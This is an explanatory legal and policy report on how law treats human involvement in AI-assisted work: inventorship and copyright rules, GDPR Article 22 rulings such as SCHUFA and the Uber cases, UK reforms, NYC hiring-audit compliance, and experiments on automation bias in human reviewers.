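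When several people work together, courts need to know who did enough to be named. In *Pannu v. Iolab* (1998) an appeals court set out three conditions, now known as the Pannu factors. As Squire Patton Boggs' *New Inventorship Guidance on AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025) summarises them, each joint inventor must:

- contribute in some significant manner to the conception of the invention or to its reduction to practice (making it work);
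- make a contribution that is "not insignificant in quality" compared with the whole invention;
- do more than explain well-known concepts or the current state of the art.

In February 2024 the U.S. Patent and Trademark Office applied these factors to people working with AI. Under its guidance, a person who contributed significantly to each claim could be the inventor even if the software also contributed. Merely giving an AI system a problem was not enough, but designing a prompt to draw out a particular solution might be.

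The office withdrew all of this in its *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025), published on 28 November. It now treats AI as a tool and applies the same conception test as for any other invention. The Pannu factors now apply only when two or more people may be joint inventors. IPWatchdog's *USPTO Issues New AI Inventorship Guidance, Snubs Vidal’s Approach* (2025) reports that the office presented the change as carrying out a January 2025 executive order on American leadership in AI.

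Suppose a chemist claims a battery with a new coating, which she devised, and a new electrolyte, which an AI system suggested when she asked for candidates. In 2024 she could probably have named herself as inventor of the whole battery, since the coating was a significant contribution. Under the current guidance, according to AIPPI's *USPTO Issues New Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions*, a person must form the definite and permanent idea of each claimed feature. Whether she did so for the electrolyte depends on what "form" means. If understanding and adopting the AI's suggestion is enough, she qualifies, and so would a colleague who only read the output. If the idea has to originate with her, the battery has no inventor, and she can patent only the coating.

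Dropping the "significant contribution" test had some benefits. The Pannu factors were designed to sort out credit among people who could all be named as inventors, and nobody now has to use them to compare a person's contribution with a machine's. Lawyers can rely on decades of rulings about conception, and a dated laboratory notebook is good evidence of it. An engineer who uses AI only to check her calculations no longer has to wonder whether a special test applies.

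But the office also lost a way of handling mixed cases. A significant contribution is a matter of degree, so the chemist could invent only part of the battery and still patent it. The office has replaced that vague term with "conception", which is all or nothing for each claim and is ambiguous when the idea comes from a machine. Because the order is meant to promote AI, the office presumably hopes for the lenient reading. A rival who wants to invalidate a valuable patent will argue for the strict one, and judges, who are not bound by the guidance, will decide.

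China's Supreme People's Court has moved closer to the abandoned American approach. According to 安 (2026), in *最高法明确涉AI知产纠纷案件审理规则，专家详解*, a person who uses AI to complete an invention is the inventor if she made a creative contribution to the invention's substantive features. So the chemist would probably qualify there because of her coating.

### One picture under seven approaches

Suppose a designer writes 50 prompts for a picture of a lamp, revising each one after seeing the result. She keeps the last picture, removes a few blemishes by hand and saves every version. The legal outcomes below are estimates, because no court has ruled on these exact facts.

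| Approach | Question | Evidence she needs | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| U.S. Copyright Office | Which parts did a person create? | Versions before and after retouching | Her retouching at most, if it is more than trivial |
| Chinese courts | Did her choices shape the picture? | Original prompts, settings and successive versions | Protected, but probably not if she had lost the records |
| United Kingdom, section 9(3) | Who made the necessary arrangements? | Proof that she ran the process | She owns it, unless the originality requirement defeats the claim |
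| EU originality test | Does the picture reflect her free and creative choices? | More than her own word, ideally the saved versions | Uncertain, and better than in the Prague case |
| Japanese guidance | Did her instructions and selections contribute creatively? | The prompts and how she revised them | Possibly protected if the prompts specify details |
| South Korean registration | What did a person add or arrange? | The retouching, since one picture has no arrangement of parts | Little or nothing |
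| American design patent on the lamp | Did she conceive the design? | Sketches or notes that predate the software's version | Doubtful if she first saw the lamp's shape on the screen |

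## European and British rulings on human involvement in decisions

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. If an employee took part in the refusal, the lender can argue that the article does not apply, so it has an interest in showing how much its staff did.

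### What "solely" invites

Article 22 in effect bans companies from letting software alone make a decision about a person unless the decision is necessary for a contract with that person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. When the company relies on a contract or on consent, it must let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the result.

Adding a person to the process looks like an easy way to avoid these rules. Suppose the Dublin lender's software refuses 300 applications overnight, and in the morning an employee clicks "confirm" on each, spending ten seconds a file and finishing in 50 minutes. On a literal reading of Article 22, none of the 300 refusals is based solely on software. *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*, a note from the barristers' chambers Cloisters, calls the word "solely" a long-standing concern.

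Europe's data protection regulators rejected the literal reading in joint guidelines, last revised in 2018. The guidelines require meaningful oversight, not a token gesture, by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. That person should also consider all the relevant data. The employee with the confirm button fails at least the last of these conditions. But the guidelines do not bind the courts, and "token" also has borderline cases, such as an employee who spends three minutes on each file and could read the main figures yet never disagree with the software.

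The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, tried to be more specific in a draft it published for comment, *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025). According to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*, the draft said that reviewers must have real authority to overrule the software and must use it when a case warrants it. The final version, from July 2025, also requires them to consider all relevant factors beyond the algorithm's inputs, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*. A reviewer who sees only the score and the data behind it would therefore not meet this requirement, however long she looked at them.

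### The score that was already a decision

SCHUFA, a private German company, sells lenders scores that estimate how likely a person is to repay. After SCHUFA supplied negative information about a woman called OQ in the court papers, a lender refused her a loan. When she asked SCHUFA for her data, it told her the score and outlined its method, but refused to disclose the factors and their weights, which it considered trade secrets. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

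On the ordinary understanding of Article 22, that was a good defence. SCHUFA only prepared the ground, and a lender took the decision afterwards. The EU's top court rejected it in the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA judgment, by applying the article's three conditions to the score instead of the refusal:

1. There must be a decision. The court held that the word is broad enough to include a calculated probability that someone will repay.
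2. The decision must rest solely on automated processing. SCHUFA's computers produced the score from personal data, so it did.
3. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects. The German court that referred the case had found that too low a score leads a bank to refuse the loan "in almost all cases".

A score is therefore itself an automated decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it or, as the court also put it, when the score plays a "determining role". The judges worried that counting only the lender's refusal as a decision would leave a gap in protection. SCHUFA would owe OQ no explanation because it had decided nothing, and the lender could not explain the score because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

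Since the judgment, a lawyer has to look for the output that effectively settled the matter, rather than the last step before the refusal, which was often taken by a person. An employee who signs the refusal an hour later does not undo an automated decision already made. This makes it much harder for a lender to present an automated decision as a human one by adding a signature at the end.

The judgment shifts the uncertainty from what "solely" means to what "strongly" means. Suppose three banks buy the same scores, and each receives 200 applications from people whose scores are too low. The first refuses 196, the second 150 and the third 110. The score clearly plays a determining role at the first bank and probably does not at the third, but the judgment gives little help with the second. The court relied on a factual finding about how lenders behave (Verfassungsblog, 2023), so the same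 score could be a decision at one bank and mere preparation at another. SCHUFA may not know which, because the banks have the refusal figures.

Refusal rates also measure how often a bank's decisions agree with the score, which is weak evidence that the score influenced them, as the dispute over Colorado's rules showed. A bank that never looked at the score but studied the same debts might refuse nearly the same people.

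The judgment's reach is less clear when one organisation both runs the software and takes the decision. The court was worried about a gap involving three parties, and the Dublin lender can't blame a credit agency for its own chatbot. But "determining role" describes an in-house recommendation just as well. According to a Dutch government document published by the Eerste Kamer (2025), the Dutch senate, the judgment covers a decision that mainly depends on an automatically generated probability, even if a person takes the final decision.

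Dutch agencies use software to choose which citizens to investigate. In its advice to the government, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2024) accepted such selection without a special law, provided the agency first checks the risk of discrimination and a person then meaningfully assesses each selected case. This standard is sensible if being selected has no consequences for the citizen, but less convincing if the agency stops her benefit while it investigates.

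SCHUFA has affected credit checks elsewhere. PPC Land reports that Austria's regulator ruled in September 2025 that automated credit-scoring indicators were unlawful under Article 22. In August 2026 a Berlin court upheld an order against a solar company that ran automated credit checks on customers before visiting their homes.

### The team in Krakow

Eight months before SCHUFA, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal decided three linked cases brought by drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. In one, four drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for alleged fraud claimed that algorithms had dismissed them. Uber replied that its software flagged suspicious behaviour, which a specialist risk team in Krakow then investigated, and that at least two members of the team had to agree before it permanently closed an account. The district court had accepted this explanation in 2021.

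The appeal court overturned that finding in April 2023. As Fountain Court, another barristers' chambers, reports, the judges thought the reviews were little more than "a purely symbolic act", so the decisions were solely automated. Uber's evidence had three gaps:

- The drivers had no opportunity to be heard, according to TaxiPoint, a trade news site.
- Uber did not make clear what qualifications and knowledge the reviewers had.
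- It offered no examples or figures for cases in which the team had spoken to a driver after a temporary block and then decided whether to close the account, according to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of the ruling. (The summary ends by reporting the opposite result, which looks like the finding that the appeal court overturned.)

The two courts differed mainly about evidence. The district court relied on Uber's description of its procedure, which required two employees to agree. The appeal court wanted to know what the employees had actually done. The requirement is less demanding than it sounds, because two people who each glance at a fraud flag will agree quickly. Uber lost because it didn't show that its employees had done more, and only Uber could have shown this.

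The Ola case concerned drivers' access to their data, including a "fraud probability score" that the company had assigned to each of them. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, that score met the test for an automated decision, as did the methods the companies in the three cases used to assign rides, set prices and rate drivers. So the Amsterdam judges were already willing to treat a score as a decision. The drivers won a right to information about the logic behind these systems. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* adds that the companies could not use trade secrets to withhold information needed to explain the decisions.

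That right was slow to produce results. In October 2023 a court found that Uber had not complied and ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties, according to *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties* by the drivers' union ADCU.

### Suspend now, review later

In August 2026 the Dutch regulator fined Uber €824,990,000 for automated decisions about drivers and for telling them too little about those decisions. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and covered events between 2018 and 2022. The French regulator, CNIL, cooperated in the investigation. According to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), Uber broke the rules by using automated systems to temporarily deactivate drivers suspected of fraud, and to temporarily or permanently deactivate drivers with low customer ratings. The regulators found a "complete absence of human intervention".

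Uber disputes this. A spokesperson told Reuters that its policies include human reviews (Sterling, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). The company says that fraud suspensions were usually brief, that it never automated a permanent deactivation, and that it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. Uber has appealed, and no court has made a final decision yet, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*.

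Part of this dispute is about whether a suspension and its later review count as one decision or two. Suppose software suspends a driver on Monday and a person clears him on Wednesday. Uber can describe this as a single decision in which a person had the last word, while the regulator treats the suspension as a separate decision that no person made. The regulator's approach fits the purpose of Article 22 better, because a driver who normally earns €150 a day has lost €300 by the time anyone looks at his file. It also makes proof easy, since the company's logs record when the suspension and review happened.

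The foundation WIE International has brought a class action, described in Rechtspraak's *Stichting WIE International v Uber BV en Uber Technologies Inc*, arguing that Uber also breaks Article 22 when it automatically assigns trips to drivers and sets their pay for each one. Uber has to do both within seconds for a very large number of trips, so a person could not review each decision in advance. If the court agrees that these decisions are significant, Uber could not comply by improving its human review and would have to rely on one of the exceptions.

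In November 2025, the European Commission proposed making those exceptions easier to use. Its plan would turn Article 22 from an individual right into a list of conditions for lawful automation. According to PPC Land, the plan would state that a company may make a decision solely by automated means even if a person could have made it. It was still a proposal in August 2026.

### Britain lowers the stakes

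The United Kingdom kept a copy of the GDPR when it left the EU, and Parliament rewrote Article 22 of that copy in the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*. Under the new version, a decision counts as solely automated if it had "no meaningful human involvement". Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* gives 5 February 2026 as the start date and notes that the change isn't retroactive.

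The new definition puts the regulators' reading of "solely" into the statute, so a lender can no longer argue for the literal reading. It does not explain "meaningful". *Part 5 Data protection and privacy* of the act lets ministers make regulations stating that certain kinds of case do, or do not, involve a person meaningfully. Such regulations could settle common cases quickly, but a government keen on automation could also use them to declare a cursory check sufficient.

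Parliament also made most decisions without meaningful human involvement lawful, provided the company tells people about them and lets them give their views, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British regulator, describes the overall change as a move from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards", as quoted in Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*.

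Companies have much less reason to fake human reviews when less depends on whether a person was involved. Suppose a British lender refuses 1,000 applications a month. Reviewing each for 15 minutes before refusing it would take 250 hours. If software decides and 50 applicants ask for a person, who spends half an hour on each, the reviews take 25 hours, and the lender has no need to pretend that someone reviewed the other 950. An EU lender that cannot rely on an exception still has a reason to claim human involvement, as does a British lender that uses health data. The weakness of the British approach is that applicants have to know they can ask for a person. In a Dutch survey reported by PPC Land, nearly two in five people did not know they had a right to human intervention.

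### The British guidance and its examples

The ICO published draft guidance on the new law in March 2026. It had not finished it by 13 November, when ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report on advertising, still called the guidance "forthcoming". The draft, ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), requires human involvement to be active and "not just a token gesture". The reviewer should:

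- review the decision at a point when she can still affect the outcome;
- be able to influence the outcome, with discretion and authority to alter it;
- have the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks;
- take into account the relevant data and factors.

A person has to take part in every decision. Spot checks are not enough, because unchecked decisions have no human involvement. Someone who only designed the system or entered the data does not count as involved. The organisation should also keep a record of how the person took part.

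The ICO's examples are mostly clear cases. If an algorithm predicts a factory worker's productivity and sets his pay for each shift, the decision is solely automated. A bank's automatic offer of a higher credit limit is also solely automated if a person looks at it only when the customer objects. In the example of meaningful involvement, a clocking-in system flags an employee who has often been late, and a human-resources manager reviews the data and decides to issue a warning. The example leaves out whether the manager ever decides against a warning, which is what a tribunal would most want to know. Lateness is also easy to check, whereas a manager who receives a "72% likely to underperform" flag has much less to review.

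Under the draft, software also makes no decision when it merely applies a simple rule set by a person, such as which payment cards a shop accepts. This line may cause trouble. A lender might say the same of its rule to refuse anyone with a score below 550. The ICO would presumably reply that calculating the score evaluates the applicant, as in its example of a lettings platform that judges would-be tenants by their history. But a rule to refuse anyone with three missed payments needs only counting. Whether an applicant refused under that rule gets the safeguards may depend on whether counting her missed payments is an evaluation.

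Employers seem to find the new test hard to apply. On the day it published the draft, the ICO reported on its work with more than 30 employers. Many relied on recruitment software without effective human oversight, according to A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations*.

### Designing software that people can overrule

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them in use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations. The Dutch regulator's 2025 draft drew on Article 14 as a guide to the purpose of human involvement, which is to protect people from the harmful effects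 of algorithms.

Article 14 of the AI Act does not yet apply, because the EU postponed it to December 2027 along with other high-risk duties. Once it applies, a lender could still buy a scorecard that is easy to overrule and give it to an employee who never overrules it. A separate duty requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, but neither duty determines whether a particular loan refusal was solely automated under the GDPR.

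Article 14 of the EU AI Act has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum where it would be disproportionate, which could exempt many of the most likely users.

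The benefit depends on the officers checking "separately". Suppose the software produces 100 false matches and an officer wrongly confirms 20% of them. If two officers err independently, 20 get past the first and only four get past both. If the second officer can see that a colleague has confirmed a match, and goes along with it 95% of the time, 19 get past both. Two officers looking at the same blurred picture will tend to make the same mistakes, so the real figure would probably be between four and 19. Uber's pair of reviewers in Krakow had the same weakness, since two signatures do not show that either reviewer thought independently.

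### Proving that a person was involved

Companies mostly lost these cases, so the rulings are a better guide to which evidence fails than to which succeeds. Of these courts, only the Amsterdam district court accepted a company's account of its human reviewers, and the appeal court reversed its ruling.

| Evidence | Where it mattered | Its weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Records of individual cases | Uber gave no examples, and the ICO wants a record of how a person took part | Staff can complete a form without thinking |
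| Training and authority | Uber did not show its reviewers' qualifications | They show what a reviewer could do, not what she did |
| Hearing the person affected | Uber's drivers had no such chance | It is slow, and the company may ignore the answer |
| Time of the review | The regulators found that nobody intervened before Uber suspended drivers | An early review can still be superficial |
| Rate of changed outcomes | Low scores led to refusal "in almost all cases" in SCHUFA | Accurate software also gives a reviewer little to change |
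| Time spent on each file | None of these rulings turned on it, though Colorado's new rules mention it | Some files are easy |

The rate of changed outcomes can't show by itself whether a person properly reviewed the files, though it is the most tempting figure for a regulator because one number covers thousands of them. If the Dublin employee overturns six of 300 refusals, the rate is 2% whether she read every file and found the software nearly always right or clicked through them and overturned six arbitrarily.

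The lender could test this by planting 20 files in which the refusal is plainly wrong, such as one where the software has entered a salary as a debt. If she catches 17, the low rate seems to reflect good software. If she catches two, her 300 confirmations are worth little, even if a log shows that she spent three minutes on every file.

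## Compliance records: what happened when the rules were applied

The Uber and SCHUFA judgments show how courts handled a few contested decisions. Most organisations never reach court, so the only evidence of how they interpret a vague rule is in compliance records, such as the documents they publish and the checks regulators carry out. New York City has the fullest set of these records because, since July 2023, its employers have had to publish a yearly bias audit of hiring software that carries enough weight in their decisions.

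### A search of 391 employers

In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) investigated what a job seeker could learn under the law. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students looked up 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They searched the company's website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages for an audit report and a notice telling candidates about the software. The researchers drew the employers at random from a list made up largely of firms that had recently hired Cornell graduates, so professional jobs are over-represented.

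Researchers found 18 audits and 13 notices. Among the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, they found 14 audits and 12 notices. Only 11 employers had published both documents in a form that met the researchers' understanding of the law.

The study doesn't show how many of the 267 employers broke the law. An employer decides for itself whether its software outweighs every other criterion, and it need not tell anyone how it decided. Two employers can use the same product and have different legal duties because they weigh its scores differently. The search results are consistent with any compliance rate from 5%, if the law covered all 267 employers, to 100%, if it covered only the 14 with audits.

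Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that people outside the firm cannot tell whether it broke the rules or was exempt. They give seven possible reasons why a search might find nothing. Each would leave different evidence, but nobody has the right to ask for it.

| Why a search finds nothing | Main cause | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| The employer uses no such tool | The law does not apply | Software contracts |
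| It uses a tool but has decided that the law does not cover it | Vague wording, or a convenient reading of it | A written explanation, with the weight given to the score |
| It has never heard of the law | Weak publicity | Its reply to a letter from the city |
| It is still looking for an auditor | Cost, or a shortage of auditors | Dated correspondence with auditors |
| It has an audit and keeps it private | Fear of lawsuits | A duty to file audits with the city |
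| It sends notices by email or post | None, since this is allowed | Copies of the messages |
| It posted the documents where few people would look | A loose duty to publish | A central public register |

Vague wording seems the most likely explanation in only one row, though that row may cover many employers. When the researchers and Consumer Reports wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 said the law did not apply to them. These replies are weak evidence about the employers that didn't respond, since a firm that knew it was breaking the law had good reason not to answer. Two of the remaining three supplied audits. The third said it used such tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York City. The count includes that employer among the companies without an audit, even though the law had changed what it did.

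One employer published an audit but said in a long disclaimer that, in its opinion, the law did not cover the tool. Others announced that they did not rely solely on software, but that alone does not exempt an employer from the law.

### Audits that employers kept to themselves

Fear of lawsuits is a plausible reason for employers not to publish their audits. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and the software advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women. The women's selection rate is 0.8 of the men's. Federal regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. New York City sets no minimum, so an employer with a ratio of 0.6 complies by publishing it, but doing so gives evidence to any rejected candidate who wants to sue. The city's fine is at most $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 over a year for a single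 continuing violation, and a discrimination case can cost far more.

Of the 386 ratios in the audits that Wright and colleagues collected, only nine were below 0.8. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below 0.8. Several auditors also had clients who paid for an audit of a tool covered by the law and then declined to post the audit. Those clients had no doubt that the law covered their tools, so a clearer definition would not have changed their behaviour.

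*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) reports a longer search, which had found 116 audits in 44 reports by early November 2024, after hundreds of hours of work. The researchers found audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, although an industry report says more than 98% of them use applicant-tracking software. The gap is weaker evidence of noncompliance than it seems, because the law does not cover software that only stores and forwards CVs. The researchers also noticed that employers were replacing old audits with new ones at the same web address, so the earlier record was lost unless someone had saved a copy.

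Even the published ratios are less reliable than they look, because many applicants do not state their sex or race. If the example above also included 20 applicants of unknown sex, and all of them were women who did not advance, the women's rate would be 40 out of 120 and the ratio would drop from 0.8 to 0.67. After accounting for missing data like this, Gerchick and colleagues found that tools that seemed to satisfy the four-fifths rule could often be failing it.

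### Thirty-two companies checked twice

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reported on how New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced the law over its first two years. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the department had reviewed the audits posted by 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 potential problems.

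The gap between the department's one violation and the state auditors' 17 potential violations probably comes mostly from how hard each side looked, rather than from vagueness in the law. According to *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by the consultants Timko and Schmidt, the 32 companies came from lists of firms that had already published audits, so the question of whether the law covered their software hardly arose. The 17 potential violations concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and the way companies had posted the results. The department largely did not use its formal workbook for such reviews or consult the city's technology office. "Independence" has borderline cases too, however, and a few of the 17 may be open to argument.

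The department relied on complaints and received few. When the Comptroller's staff tested the city's 311 telephone line, 75% of their calls about hiring software never reached the department. In one case the operator advised the caller to complain to the employer. Candidates are also less likely to complain if they can't tell that software scored them. Wright and colleagues had understood the law to give the department no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the Comptroller concluded that it had this power and rarely used it.

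The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that its resources were limited. But it received almost no complaints and had no list of covered employers, so it would have seen little evidence whether or not employers were complying. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. The recommendations it declined included studying why complaints were so rare and looking for unreported violations, the two steps most likely to show how many employers had wrongly exempted themselves.

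Enforcement has since become more vigorous. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's alert from November, describes a bigger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division at the enforcement agency. The commissioner, Sam Levine, previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, and his early priorities include algorithmic decisions, pricing and subscriptions. The firm advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. If the number of published audits rises while the definition stays the same, weak enforcement was keeping the number low. If inspectors repeatedly find that employers have defensible reasons why the law does not apply, the definition is at fault.

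### Sorting AI systems by risk

The EU has no such record for its high-risk rules, which do not apply until December 2027. Researchers have instead tested whether it is possible to tell which systems the rules will cover. For *AI Act* (2023), appliedAI, a German initiative that promotes AI in business, classified more than 100 systems from ordinary company functions, using the drafts then under negotiation. It classified 18% as high-risk and 42% as low-risk, and could not decide about the other 40%. The true share of high-risk systems could therefore have been anywhere from 18% to 58%. According to appliedAI, the areas where classification was unclear included critical infrastructure, employment and law enforcement.

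The 40% figure does not show that companies were confused about their own products, because appliedAI did the classifying, as recorded in the appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risk Classification Database* (2024), which includes this batch of 106 systems. Its staff worked from descriptions in a library of use cases, and the institute acknowledges that some results were unclear because the descriptions lacked detail. If an entry says only that a tool "supports recruitment", and nobody knows whether it ranks applicants or schedules their interviews, a call to the maker would settle the classification. If everybody knows that the tool sorts applicants into groups for a recruiter to read in any order, and people still disagree, the law's wording is responsible. The 40% figure combines both kinds of doubt.

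The figure is also out of date because the analysis predates the Article 6(3) exemption, which takes some systems out of the high-risk category but adds another judgment about each of them.

A larger and more recent study, the appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, looked at 628 German AI startups. The institute again did the classifying, judging each startup by the riskiest use of its product and combining legal expertise, a language model's suggestions and manual checks. It could not classify 69 of them (11%). Of the rest, 270 were low-risk, 147 had only transparency duties, 142 were high-risk and none fell under a ban. The high-risk share of all 628 was therefore between 23% and 34%, depending on how many of the 69 were high-risk, a much narrower range than in 2023.

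The final text of the act may deserve some of the credit for the improvement, but the two studies used different samples and methods. A startup's product is also usually easier to identify than a system inside a large company's logistics department. More importantly, neither study can show whether a second team would reach the same conclusions, because each system got only one verdict.

The European Commission published draft guidelines on high-risk systems in 2026, and Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #32* (2026) calls them the most detailed indication so far of how regulators are likely to apply the rules. To test the guidelines, two teams could separately classify the same 100 systems from full descriptions, first without the guidelines and then with them. If the teams agreed on 70 systems the first time and 90 the second, that would suggest the guidelines make classification more consistent.

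### Newspapers that do not mention AI

Researchers can check disclosure by comparing what publishers declare with what a detector finds. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) applies the commercial detector Pangram to 186,000 articles that 1,500 newspapers published online in the summer of 2025. Pangram flagged about 9% as partly or wholly AI-generated, with higher rates in small local papers and in topics such as weather and technology. The researchers read 200 of the flagged articles and found that the author had disclosed AI use in seven cases and the publisher in 12.

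The reliability of the 9% figure depends on the detector's error rates, especially how often it flags human writing. When most articles are human-written, a small change in that rate can greatly change the estimate. Suppose the detector catches 95% of the articles that contain AI text. If it wrongly flags 1% of those that do not, a true rate of 8.5% would produce the observed 9%. If it wrongly flags 5%, the true rate is only 4.4%, and slightly more than half of the flagged articles are human work.

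Detector errors affect the finding on disclosure much less. In the bad case, about 94 of the 200 articles would contain AI text. Even if all seven authors who disclosed AI use were among them, 87 of the 94, or 93%, would have no disclosure. A poor detector could therefore halve the estimate of how much AI newspapers use while barely changing the estimate of how rarely their writers disclose it.

Mixed text is the hardest to detect, and better software can only partly fix this. A detector relies on many faint statistical signs. If each sentence, taken alone, pointed to the right answer 60% of the time, a detector that went with the majority would be right about 90% of the time over an article of 41 independent sentences. Over a five-sentence passage it would be right 68% of the time, and it would first have to work out where the passage began. A reporter who rewrites the machine's sentences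 also removes some of the signs. After enough rewriting, the passage may be a borderline case of AI-generated text, with no correct answer for the detector to find. The category "partially AI-generated" covers everything from one pasted paragraph to a thorough rewrite, and these differ a good deal in ways that might matter to readers.

These findings don't measure violations of a law. American newspapers generally had no legal duty to label AI text in 2025. The EU's Article 50, which came into force a year later, exempts reviewed text, so a publisher could comply without labeling any of its AI articles, even if all of them were detected. An inspector would need the editing records to find violations.

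Flagged articles were 8.2 times more likely than human-labelled ones to contain hallucinated (invented) claims, which is indirect evidence that review was sometimes superficial. The ratio does not show how common such claims were, and editors may have been just as careless with human copy that contained fewer of them. Still, the Commission expects a reviewer at least to check the facts. The researchers also examined 45,000 opinion pieces from *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post* and *The Wall Street Journal*. These were 6.4 times more likely to contain AI text than news articles in the same papers, and many of the flagged pieces were published under the names of prominent public figures. Outside contributors write a large share of opinion pages, and a paper's rules for its own reporters may not cover them.

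### What copyright registrations can tell

The U.S. Copyright Office requires applicants to declare AI material that is more than de minimis. In January 2025, it reported that it had registered hundreds of works containing such material. The Office handles about half a million applications a year, or roughly 900,000 between its March 2023 guidance and that report. Even 900 declared works would be 0.1% of that total.

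That seems very low, but it can't be compared with the 9% for newspapers because the applications cover songs, photographs and software as well as text. Many people who use AI have nothing to declare, while others may not have read the guidance or may have kept quiet on purpose. The total doesn't show which explanation is most common.

The published refusals are also a poor sample. Thaler, Allen and Sahni are well known because they contested the Office's decisions, each seeking more than the Office would grant. An artist who accepts a narrower claim gets a limited certificate and no publicity. The Office could learn far more by choosing 1,000 recent applications at random and asking the applicants for their working files. If, say, 80 contained undeclared AI material, an examiner could sort them into obvious omissions and close calls. Only the close calls would be evidence that the rule is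 poorly worded.

### Telling vague wording from neglect

A 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller, as summarised in BABL AI's *DiNapoli Audit Warns of Gaps in AI Oversight*, found that the state's Office for the Aging was not sure whether an AI companion device for older people came under the state's AI policy. The audit also found that the Department of Motor Vehicles had exempted its facial recognition system from review, although the guidelines clearly defined such systems as AI. An example in the policy might have answered the Office for the Aging's question, but the Department of Motor Vehicles needed someone to check that it followed the guidelines.

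A regulator can't do that checking without a list of the tools in use. City & State (2026) reports that the Comptroller returned to New York City's agencies in August and found that the city still had no complete list of their AI tools. Private employers have even less reason to provide one voluntarily.

The most useful record would be a short statement from each organisation that considers itself exempt, giving its reason. The EU's register of Article 6(3) exemptions will come close to this. Regulators could read a sample of entries to see whether the doubtful ones tend to rely on the same phrase. Providers that decide their software is not an AI system will not appear in the register, so the dispute over regression scorecards will remain as hard to observe as New York's hiring tools.

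Colorado's presumption of influence should bring out similar evidence once enforcement begins, because a lender that sent no notices will have to produce its files. A lender with records of independent review probably read the rules and decided in good faith, perhaps wrongly, that they didn't apply. A lender with no such records may never have considered the question, in which case a more precise definition of "materially influence" would not have helped its applicants.

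## Experiments on whether human reviewers correct machines

Laws that require human review assume that reviewers catch mistakes. A lender's record that a person reviewed every refusal doesn't show whether the reviews caught any. Researchers can test the assumption by giving people advice with deliberate errors and counting how often they accept the errors.

### From pilots to radiologists

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, traces the idea of automation bias, or relying too much on a machine, to aviation research. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), in 2010 Parasuraman and Manzey combined studies from aviation, medicine and the military and attributed the bias to how people divide their attention.

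In one experiment, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from new AI software. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

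Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) applies this kind of evidence to law. It reviews 41 policies and concludes that people are mostly unable to do what the policies ask of them. It also argues that human oversight makes faulty software look more legitimate than it is. Green proposes requiring agencies to show evidence that their form of review works before relying on it. Legislators seem to have taken the opposite approach. Spatola's *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (2026) describes human review as quickly becoming the default safeguard in American rules on government AI.

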